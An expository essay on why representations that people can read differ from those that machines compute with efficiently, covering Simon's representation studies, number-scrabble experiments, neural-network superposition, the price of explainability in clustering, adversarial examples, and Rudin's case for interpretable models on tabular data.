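# Human-interpretable and machine-efficient representations: why they diverge and how they might be combined

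## What makes a representation easy for a person and what makes it easy for a machine

A representation is a way of encoding information that makes some operations on it easy and others hard. XLVIII and 48 represent the same number, but 48 is easier to multiply. People and computers often do best with different representations. A person can follow a sentence, a sketch or a short list of rules. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. It computes with long lists of other numbers, and people can learn almost nothing by looking at them.

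A representation is readable (or interpretable) if a person can use it to follow what is going on and predict what comes next. It is machine-efficient if it lets a computer do its job with few computing resources. Sometimes one representation is both. When none is, people have difficulty checking a machine's work, correcting it or learning from it, and researchers disagree about what to do.

### Same information, different work

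Two representations can hold the same facts and still differ greatly in what a user can do with them. In *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), Herbert Simon called two representations *informationally equivalent* if each contains enough information to construct the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, drawing the same conclusions from each takes about the same amount of computation. Simon allowed a looser version of the second definition, in which the amounts of computation can differ by a constant factor, so that a fast computer and a slow one of the same design still count as equivalent.

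Simon's example is a rectangle ABCD, twice as long as it is high. A line EF cuts it down the middle into two squares, and a diagonal runs from A to C. The problem is to determine whether the two lines cross inside the rectangle. One could prove that they do from the axioms of geometry. One could also use coordinates, putting D at (0, 0) and B at (2, 1), so that EF is the line x = 1 and the diagonal is y = 1 − x/2, and solve for the crossing point, (1, ½). Or one could draw the figure and look. All three methods use the same information, but people generally find the proof hardest and the drawing easiest. Coordinates would be easiest for a program that can solve equations but can't process images.

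Simon defines a representation as a way of organising data together with the operations that are fast on data in that form. A list makes it quick to find the next item, while an array makes it quick to find the item at row 3, column 2. The same hardware can run either, so it does not determine which form to use, although it makes some forms require less computation than others.

Nine years later, Simon and the psychologist Jill Larkin quantified the difference in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They used a physics problem with three pulleys, two weights and some ropes, which asks for the ratio of the weights when everything hangs still. They wrote the facts down once as a list of formal sentences and once with each fact indexed by its location, as in a sketch. The physics rules and the seven steps of the solution were the same in both forms. With the list,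 a solver has to search at each step for the sentences that mention the right rope, and at the last step must also read the whole list to check that no other rope holds the second weight. Larkin and Simon counted 138 times that the solver examined an element over the seven steps. With the sketch, the next fact is at the current location or beside it, with at most two neighbouring locations to try, so the solver does almost no searching.

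The figure of 138 comes from a model, not from watching people, and it assumes a reader who scans the list line by line. A program with a good index to the list would skip most of that work, so the amount of work depends on both the list and its reader. Larkin and Simon make the same point about alphabets. By their account, Serbian and Croatian are almost the same spoken language, yet readers trained on Cyrillic struggle with the Roman version, and vice versa. In *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, David Waszek (2022) objects that not every difference between written or drawn representations is computational. That may well be right about scientific practice, but computational differences already explain much of what separates people from machines here.

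### Number scrabble

In number scrabble, two players take turns picking a number from 1 to 9, without repeats. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Cleve Moler (2011) calls the game Pick15 in *TicTacToe Magic* and works through an example. Green takes 8, Blue takes 4, and Green takes 2. Blue has to take 5 to stop Green from completing 2 + 5 + 8. Blue then threatens 4 + 5 + 6, so Green takes 6. Green now holds 2, 6 and 8, and can win with either 1 + 6 + 8 or 2 + 6 + 7. Blue can block only one of these, and loses.

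Most people need a moment, and perhaps a pencil, to check that. It gets easier with a magic square, a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are the grid's three rows, three columns and two diagonals. Number scrabble is therefore the same game as noughts and crosses, because picking a number marks a square and three numbers that add up to 15 make three in a row. In the sample game, many children would spot at once that Green held three corners, with the top row and the right-hand column both open.

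The grid also makes it easier to see how many winning sets each number belongs to. The number 5 belongs to four, each even number to three and each other odd number to two. On the board, 5 is in the centre, the even numbers are in the corners and the other odd numbers are on the sides, so a player can count the lines through each. A player with only the numbers would have to add up combinations to find out.

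A program gains almost nothing from the switch. Moler's program offers number scrabble, noughts and crosses, and a hybrid that prints the numbers in the squares, but it uses the same 3-by-3 grid for all three, with 1 for a Green cell, −1 for a Blue one and 0 for an empty one. In every version, it finds a winner by adding up each of the eight lines and looking for a total of 3 or −3. A total of 2 means Green is one move from winning. Even a program that stored the players' numbers and tested the eight sets against 15 would need about the same small number of sums.

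Jiajie Zhang (1993), in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, tested how much the way a game is represented affects its difficulty for people. Each of 80 students played one of four versions of tic-tac-toe against a computer. In the line version, a player won by taking three circles in a line. In the number version, a player needed three numbers that summed to 15. In the shape and colour versions, each big circle held several small shapes or coloured dots, and a player needed three big circles with a shape or a colour in common. The same program ran all four versions. It never lost, and students could draw only by making the right first two moves and then blocking every threat. They had to draw ten times in a row within 50 games. The line version was the easiest, followed by the colour version. The shape and number versions were the hardest, with no difference between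 them.

The shape version shows its winning sets on the screen, just as the line version does, yet it was as hard as mental addition. Zhang explains this partly by how people search, since they can look for a colour everywhere at once but must look for shapes one by one, and partly by the particular moves that each version tempted players to make. Students playing with numbers, for example, tended to pick large ones, which seem to lead to 15 sooner but don't help. In a second experiment, the computer opened differently, and the tempting moves in the line, colour and shape versions happened to be good ones. Those three versions were equally easy, while the number version still took the most games. Since people already know noughts and crosses but not the colour game, this result also suggests that familiarity can't be the main reason why lines are easy.

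The form of the game also affected what people learned from it. In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1998), 90 students each played two of the versions, where the successful strategy amounts to "take any even number, twice". Those who began with the numbers learned slowest. They were also more likely to repeat one fixed sequence, such as 2 and then 4, for all ten draws without noticing that other even numbers would work, so they learned a narrower rule than the students who could see corners.

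### What helps people

The number version is hard partly because players must keep too much in mind. George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 for a figure nearer four. An item is a chunk, meaning anything the person already knows as one thing. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, illustrates this with experiments by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who showed people a position from a real chess game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters replaced 20 or more pieces almost without error, while weak players replaced hardly any. When the pieces were placed at random, the masters did only marginally better than the weak players. Their advantage came from knowing thousands of arrangements, such as a castled king behind its pawns, each of which they could remember as one chunk,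 rather than from any special visual memory.

A readable representation has few parts, and its reader already has names for them. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Kris Sankaran, 2024) gives similar criteria for statistical models. A model that predicts disease from a weighted sum of measurements is readable if most of the weights are zero, because a person can work out a prediction from the few that remain, but it becomes unwieldy with hundreds of non-zero weights. When a model finds hidden factors in its data, they help only readers who can relate them to what they already know.

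How easy a representation is to use also depends on the task. Iris Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit holds that people solve a problem better when the form of the information matches the kind of work the problem demands. A graph is better for seeing a trend and a table for finding an exact figure, so neither is easier to read in general. Simon points to Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, which gives its argument in words in the main text, in diagrams in footnotes, and in algebra in an appendix, so that readers can choose the form they prefer.

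"Readable" covers several different achievements, and Zachary Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, pulls them apart:

- **Following the whole model** (simulatability). A person could take the input and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Understanding the parts** (decomposability). Each input, number and calculation has a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree collects all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
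- **Explaining afterwards** (post-hoc interpretability). Somebody accounts for an output in words, with a highlighted picture or by pointing to similar cases, and the account need not show how the model got there.

Moler's program passes the first two tests. It wins if it can, blocks if it must and otherwise moves at random, and anyone can follow that strategy in their head. But any type of model can become hard to understand if it is too large. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree or a long list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Simple parts can also mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and weak immunity. Lipton notes that people offer only explanations of the third kind. Nobody can step through a colleague's brain, and the process that produces a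 decision may be separate from the one that produces the reasons given for it.

### What helps machines

The chips that run neural networks are fastest when they multiply and add numbers in enormous batches, as they do when multiplying a vector (an ordered list of numbers) by a matrix (a rectangular table of them). If the vector has 4,096 entries and the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, this takes nearly 17 million multiplications, and the chip does a great many of them at the same time. Methods that people find easy, such as looking up the rule that applies and then checking for exceptions, run poorly on these chips because different cases follow different steps, which leaves much of the chip idle. Zeros make a weighted sum easier to read, but the chip is well suited to dense matrices, which have few or no zeros, and zeros scattered through a matrix may save it little time.

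Training also favors continuous quantities over words and rules. A training program measures the network's error on some examples, works out which way to move each adjustable number to reduce the error, and moves it a little. This requires a system in which a small change in a number makes a small change in the result. Words and rules mostly can't be adjusted this way, because there is nothing a tenth of the way from "if" to "unless". The ordinary procedure also doesn't reward a network for giving each number its own meaning. A network can even store more features (properties of its input) than its vectors have dimensions, so that the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

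### From text to numbers and back

A language model is a neural network that continues text. First, a separate routine cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The model replaces each number with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text takes in information from the positions before it, and matrix multiplications turn the mixture into a new vector. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token on the list. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

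The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in the matrices, and they hold roughly what the model has learned. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same while people use the model. The *activations* are the intermediate vectors the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they change with each new text.

Notation could matter for such a model, though not for Moler's program, because the model receives the game as text. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) therefore tested language models on noughts and crosses both in sentences and on a board drawn with keyboard characters. It also replaced X and O with other symbols to see whether the models still performed as well, and compared the models' activations with properties of the position, such as whose turn it was and how far the game had gone.

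Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It consists of ordinary tokens, so a person can read it, and the model uses it as input for later steps. But the model still produces each token through a long computation in its activations, and the text doesn't necessarily describe all of that computation.

"Efficient" can mean three things here. Two of them are computation, the number of operations a task takes, and storage capacity, how much a given set of numbers can hold. A designer can trade these against each other. In noughts and crosses, for example, nine cells with three possible states each allow 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, many of which cannot occur in a real game. A program could store the best move for every arrangement and look it up, or it could store almost nothing and, like Moler's program, do some arithmetic at each turn.

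The remaining kind is the information that passes from one step to the next. Suppose a player leaves in the middle of a game and a friend takes over. A note of the whole board carries up to log₂ 19,683, or about 14 bits. A note of the last move carries only about 3 bits, so the friend must get the rest elsewhere. In a language model with a list of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each can hold at most 65,536 bits, though a network may not use all of that capacity. The model can also access its activations at earlier positions, so the token is not its whole memory. But when a result from the top layer has to return to the bottom layer for further processing, only the token carries it there.

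Researchers have proposed four ways to deal with the mismatch. The first is to build one representation that serves both people and machines. The second is to let the machine keep its own representation and translate it for people. The third is to teach people the machine's concepts, much as chess players learn to recognize an open file. The fourth is to divide the work so that neither people nor machines need to use the other's representation.

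## Arguments that the two must sometimes conflict

Three arguments suggest that better design can't always remove the mismatch. They concern how many features fit into a vector, how well simple rules can describe data, and what training rewards.

### More features than dimensions

Many features of a network's input seem to correspond to directions in the space of its activations. If one direction stands for "written in French" and another for "mentions a dog", a French text about a dog produces roughly the sum of the two, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A later layer can detect a feature by multiplying the activation vector and the feature's direction entry by entry and adding up the products, which the chips that run the network do well.

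If the directions are all at right angles, each feature can be read without interference from the others. Each feature could even have its own *neuron* (one entry of the vector), and a person could read the vector like a checklist. But a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, and a language model could probably use many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed what small networks do when they have more features than dimensions.

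In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the simplest case, in which one number stores two features. Feature A adds 1 to the number, and feature B subtracts 1. A network can read A by applying a *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and can read B by flipping the number's sign first. Both readings are right unless A and B are both present, in which case they cancel out and both readings are wrong.

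Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. Both then occur together in one of every 10,000 inputs, and misreading both gives an average of 0.0002 misread features per input. A network that gave A the whole dimension and ignored B would misread B in one of every 100 inputs, an average of 0.01, which is 50 times as many. The advantage of sharing disappears only when each feature is present half the time.

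Without the ReLU, even the best readout would miss half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. A linear *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations, can therefore do badly on a feature even though the network represents it and can use it.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

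Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and the others by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Numbering the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon gives these raw readings:

| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
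| 1 alone | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A ReLU removes the negative readings. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU, the false signals in the top row disappear too, although the true one shrinks to 0.69. The readings are then exactly right when features 1 and 2 are both present. They are badly wrong when features 1 and 3 are both present, because the only reading left is for feature 2, which is absent.

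Such accidents are rare when the features are rare. When each of the five is present 10% of the time, 92% of inputs contain at most one of them. At 1%, the figure is 99.9%. The network can therefore represent three extra features with only occasional mistakes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats the overlaps as the distortion that comes with the extra capacity, like the detail lost when a photo is compressed.

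The result is awkward for a person to interpret. If the pentagon is turned so that feature 1 lies along the first neuron, that neuron's activation is 0.31 when feature 2 is present, when feature 5 is present, or when feature 1 is faintly present. Neither neuron has a meaning of its own, although the two together are usually enough to identify which feature is present.

### Why large networks have so much room

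Two-dimensional examples overstate the interference that superposition causes. In a space with m dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.71 for m = 2 but only 0.016 for m = 4,096.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, m. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than a tolerance ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so as long as N is below e^(mε²/4), some set of N directions keeps every pair within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and nearly 800 million in 8,192.

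Superposition reduces the number of dimensions needed to represent features, but not the number of bits. It works because rare features carry little information. Specifying which 20 of 100,000 features are present takes only about 270 bits, a small fraction of what a vector of 4,096 activations can hold.

Shi and colleagues draw two qualifications to the exponential figure from recent proofs. First, small overlaps add up when many features are present at once. If a single fixed linear readout must work for every combination of k features, the number of dimensions has to grow nearly as fast as k². Second, computing with features is harder than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute new features of the form "A and B are both present". A layer of width m can store exponentially many such results, but a network with a fixed number of layers that can compute any chosen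 list of them can handle only about m², ignoring a logarithmic factor. That is still far more than m, so the case for sharing neurons holds, but the gain is smaller than the exponential figure suggests.

### Superposition and the benefits of scale

Language models' error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the models grow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that superposition explains much of that curve. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features were more common than others, and varied how strongly training shrank the weights to control how many features the model kept. When it kept only common features, its error was roughly the total frequency of the features it dropped, so the curve depended on the data. When it kept all the features, the error came from overlaps between them. The average squared overlap is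 about 1/m, and the error also fell as 1/m for a wide range of data.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The part of the error that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), where m is the model's width. Doubling the width would leave about 53% of that part, close to the 50% that the toy model predicts. They propose encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. If they are right, the overlap that helps a small model perform well also makes its neurons harder to read.

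The match in the numbers is suggestive, but it falls far short of showing that overlap causes the curve. For the real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature and measured overlaps only in the last matrix, which turns activations into token probabilities. Shi and colleagues point out that this leaves the intermediate layers unexamined. Liu and colleagues also say that they haven't solved their toy model mathematically and that some of the error must come from processing in those layers. A more direct test would be to train the same language model with different amounts of superposition and compare the results.

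### What crowding does and doesn't explain

A neuron can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Random starting weights can also put several features on one neuron by chance, and training may leave them there. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

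This makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for meaningful directions in an early layer of an image network. They scored each direction by the similarity of the images that activated it most, a measure they had checked against people's judgments. The directions they found scored higher than single neurons, and recordings from brains gave largely similar results. Either superposition or a simple rotation would produce this pattern.

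Someone who knows the directions of overlapping features may be able to identify them even though they are hidden at the level of single neurons. Sparse autoencoders try to find these features by rewriting activations in terms of a large learned dictionary. Overlap also makes the weights harder to interpret, because features can look connected only because they share neurons. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central issue for understanding a model as a whole rather than just its behaviour on one example.

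The capacity argument also implies that adding neurons could avoid the conflict. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a network with superposition as a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), building networks whose neurons each have a single meaning might be impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power. Weight-sparse transformers, language models in which nearly all weights are zero, are a later attempt to build similar networks.

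How much more computation the larger network would need depends on the hardware. If a computer computed only the active neurons, giving every feature its own neuron might take no more arithmetic than having features share neurons, but ordinary dense networks compute every neuron, active or not. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in *mixture-of-experts* models, which run only some of their parts on each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

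### A proved cost for simple rules

A clustering program sorts cases into k groups and tries to minimise the total distance between the cases and the centres of their groups. To calculate each distance, *k-medians* adds up the differences between the case and the centre on each measurement, and *k-means* adds up the squares of those differences. The best groups often depend on all the measurements at once, so it can be hard to say why a particular customer or patient belongs to one of them.

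In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much worse groups become if people must be able to follow the rule that assigns data to them. Their rule is a *threshold tree*, a series of yes/no questions that each use one measurement, such as "Is age above 40?". The tree has exactly one leaf for each group. The *price of explainability* is the largest ratio, across all data sets, of the cost of the best threshold tree to the cost of the best grouping of any kind.

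Here is an invented example, built on the same pattern as a data set in their proof. Six people say whether they like (1) or dislike (−1) three drinks, or have no opinion (0):

| | Tea | Coffee | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Eve | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Finn | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The best two groups are Ana, Ben and Cleo, who are each 1 away from the centre (1, 1, 1), and Dan, Eve and Finn, who are each 1 away from (−1, −1, −1). The k-medians cost is therefore 6. A threshold tree with two leaves has only one question. If that question is "Do you like tea?", the tree puts Ana with Dan, Eve and Finn. She is 5 away from their centre, so the cost rises to 10, and moving the centre doesn't lower it. Every other question also puts at least one person in the wrong group, and none gives a lower cost. The ratio for these data is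 10/6, or about 1.67.

For two groups, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the ratio can't exceed 2 under k-medians and can reach 2 − 1/d with d measurements, which is 5/3, or about 1.67, for three drinks. They also showed that the worst-case ratio must grow with the number of groups, k. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) established nearly matching upper and lower limits. The ratio is at most 1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1), and some data sets force it up to nearly ln k. The upper limit is about 3.8 for ten groups and 8.5 for a thousand. Under k-means, where one badly misplaced case counts for much more, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k.

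The upper limit for k-medians comes from a simple procedure that starts from the best groups and draws random thresholds, using only those that separate two centres, until every centre has its own leaf. Suppose a case is at distance 1 from its own centre, and the other k − 1 centres are at a large distance D, each along a different measurement. A random threshold is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one, so while j of the far centres remain, the chance that the next threshold separates the case from its own centre is about 1/(jD). That mistake raises the case's distance from its assigned centre to about D, so the expected increase at this stage is about 1/j. Summing these increases and adding the original distance of 1 gives the formula. Gupta and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is worse.

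This is the cleanest of the three arguments because it depends on neither training nor hardware. It is also the narrowest, because its bounds describe the worst possible data. Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often allow much better trees. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) takes this further by accounting for how the data arose.

How much is lost by requiring a readable rule also depends on which rules count as readable. The theorem's conditions exclude two rules that sort all six people correctly. One is "likes more drinks than they dislike", which most readers would find easier than a tree. The other is a tree with four leaves, which asks people with no opinion on tea about coffee.

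It also doesn't directly concern neural networks, which mostly make predictions from learned features, and it doesn't show that readable rules need more computation. To find the nearest of ten centres with 1,000 measurements, a program has to compare 10,000 pairs of numbers, while a threshold tree checks at most nine thresholds. The tree's result is lower in quality, however, and matching the original quality would take a longer or more complicated rule, which would use some of the computation saved.

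### Training rewards prediction

The last argument is that an image classifier learns to give the right labels, and ordinary training doesn't distinguish between patterns that people would recognise, such as ears or a tail, and other patterns that predict the label equally well. This argument doesn't assume limited space or worst-case data.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used this to explain adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier go wrong. They call a feature f useful if it goes along with the correct label y (+1 or −1) on average, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent adds to each image x whichever small allowed change δ makes y·f(x + δ) lowest. A useful feature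 that isn't robust helps the classifier on ordinary images but also gives an opponent a way to cause errors.

To find out whether such features exist, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and altered each photo slightly until a trained network put it in another class. They then labelled it with that class, so a photo that still looked like a dog to any person might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these photos alone and tested them on unaltered ones. When they had picked the new classes at random, the networks labelled 63.3% of the unaltered photos correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

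In a second version, each class was always relabeled as the same other class, and the networks still got 43.7%. This result is more impressive despite the lower score, because a network that had learned from visible shapes would have learned to call dogs cats and failed on ordinary photos. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on patterns that people don't see, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

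Later work has kept the finding but applied the explanation to fewer adversarial examples. In an early reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern, so networks can't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accordingly separates attacks that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

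Some adversarial examples may also come from superposition inside the model rather than from hidden patterns in the data. A small change to an input can slightly activate many overlapping features whose effects add up at one readout. Shi and colleagues report that, in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. In another toy experiment, by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), all 1,000 attacks failed once each class had its own dimension. The evidence from larger networks is indirect and partly contradictory, since training against attacks sometimes appears to increase the number of features a network uses.

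People may also be able to perceive these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give them. They did well above chance on most of the images. But they chose from labels the experimenters offered, which is much easier than noticing the pattern unaided.

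Removing fragile patterns usually lowers accuracy. *Ignition Phase* (2025), which still attributes adversarial examples mainly to such patterns, notes that accuracy on ordinary images commonly drops when networks are trained to resist attacks. This drop only indirectly measures how much accuracy is lost by making features readable, because a feature can survive small changes to an image and still make no sense to anyone.

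Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. The fragile classifier has no advantage on this data, but ordinary training doesn't penalize fragility. So the fact that a model is unreadable doesn't prove that making it readable would have greatly reduced its performance, and in some cases a designer might achieve readability with little loss by rewarding it during training.

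### The size of the cost

All three arguments show that the two can conflict, but none shows how much is lost in a particular system. Small changes to the data can remove the conflict. If Ana in the drinks example liked tea, and nothing else changed, the question "Do you like tea?" would sort all six people correctly. The best grouping and the best tree would then both have a cost of 5, and the ratio would be 1. Similarly, sharing dimensions between features has no benefit if there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

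Measuring how much efficiency a real network loses by being readable requires two models trained for the same task, one of them under pressure to be readable. A researcher can hold performance fixed and count the extra computation, or hold computation fixed and measure the drop in performance. Either result depends on what counts as readable and for whom. In the drinks example, making a rule about liking more drinks than one dislikes readable loses no efficiency, while doing the same for a single question about tea does.

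## First view: one representation can serve both

Making a representation readable may barely reduce its performance in practice, so a designer can look for one that suits both people and machines before settling for one that suits only machines. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of this approach, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that it is a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. A *black box* is a model that people can't follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin wants people who make high-stakes decisions to stop using black boxes wherever a readable model does as well.

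### Three rules instead of 130 factors

Rudin's claim mainly concerns tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure. On such data, neural networks and large collections of decision trees are often no more accurate than weighted sums and short lists of rules.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether the police will arrest a defendant again. It uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS, working from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, found these rules:

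- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The rules are also easier to apply without mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

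COMPAS is not a very demanding comparison, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. The better evidence is that standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted rearrest with about the same accuracy, for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

A readable model can be harder to build, however. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

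(share of cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS uses theorems to exclude most of them unseen. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. That computation happens once, before anyone uses the model.

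Readability can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1%. But the engineers could understand the simple models well enough to spot errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and fixing those helped more than changing the method.

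### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin explains these results with the *Rashomon effect*, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines the *Rashomon set* as the models of a given type that perform about as well as the best of them. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model.

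Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses polynomials to explain why. Suppose the best model of some data is the curve y = x², for x between 0 and 1. The straight line y = x − 0.125 stays within 0.125 of it. If the data are so noisy that every function within 0.125 of the curve predicts about equally well, the line is in the Rashomon set. If the data are so precise that only functions within 0.01 of the curve do as well, no straight line is in the set.

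Noise also makes complicated models less useful, because they fit chance patterns in the training data and then do worse on new cases. *Rashomon volume* measures how many models do almost equally well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proposes using it to judge whether a simple, accurate model is likely to exist before searching for one.

The argument holds only if the data are noisy enough and simple functions can approximate the complicated ones. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise, such as recognising objects. Two people with the same criminal record may behave differently after their release, whereas the objects in a photo are fixed. Very complicated networks dominate work on images and language, where there is little noise of this kind. The argument therefore supports readable models for courts and hospitals much more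 strongly than it supports readable language models.

These theorems also use "simple" in a mathematical sense. A polynomial of degree 3 is simpler than one of degree 10, but a judge may not be able to follow either.

### How large the gap is on tables

The readable models that do best on tables are often *additive*. An additive model has a separate curve for each column and adds up one number from each curve. In a model that predicts reoffending, a person can therefore look at the curve for age and see that the risk falls and then levels off. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that can also include terms for pairs of columns.

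*TabArena* (2025) compares prediction methods on 51 data sets. One of its measures, improvability, is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, averaged over the data sets. These are some of the results after tuning each method and combining several versions of it:

| Method | Improvability | Elo rating | Seconds per 1,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 6.4% | 1569 | 10.26 |
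| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 9.1% | 1446 | 1.69 |
| EBM | 14.4% | 1292 | 0.20 |
| Linear model (weighted sum) | 30.6% | 919 | 0.17 |

If the best method's error on a data set is 100, these averages correspond to an error of about 107 for RealMLP, 117 for the EBM and 144 for the linear model. The Elo ratings imply that the EBM would beat RealMLP on roughly one data set in six. The EBM is therefore less accurate than RealMLP, but it is still readable and closes most of the gap between linear models and neural networks. It also makes predictions about 50 times as fast as RealMLP, so the more readable model needs less computation here.

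Results depend on the choice of data sets. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM had a better average rank than XGBoost on a different collection of tables, although some other black boxes still did better. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes. Methods that explicitly searched for small models took much longer to train.

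Black boxes have also improved since the 2025 comparison. According to *TabAbax* (2026), the leading method on TabArena in November 2026 was Kumo-Tabular, a *tabular foundation model*, meaning a network that has learned from many other tables before it sees a new one. EBMs are probably further behind the best method than in 2025.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models do worst when the answer depends on many columns at once. Suppose three switches control one lamp, and flipping any of them turns it on or off. Knowing the positions of only two switches doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, so an additive model with terms only for single switches and pairs can't do better than guessing. Yet "the lamp is on if an odd number of switches are up" is a readable rule, so other readable models can avoid this failure.

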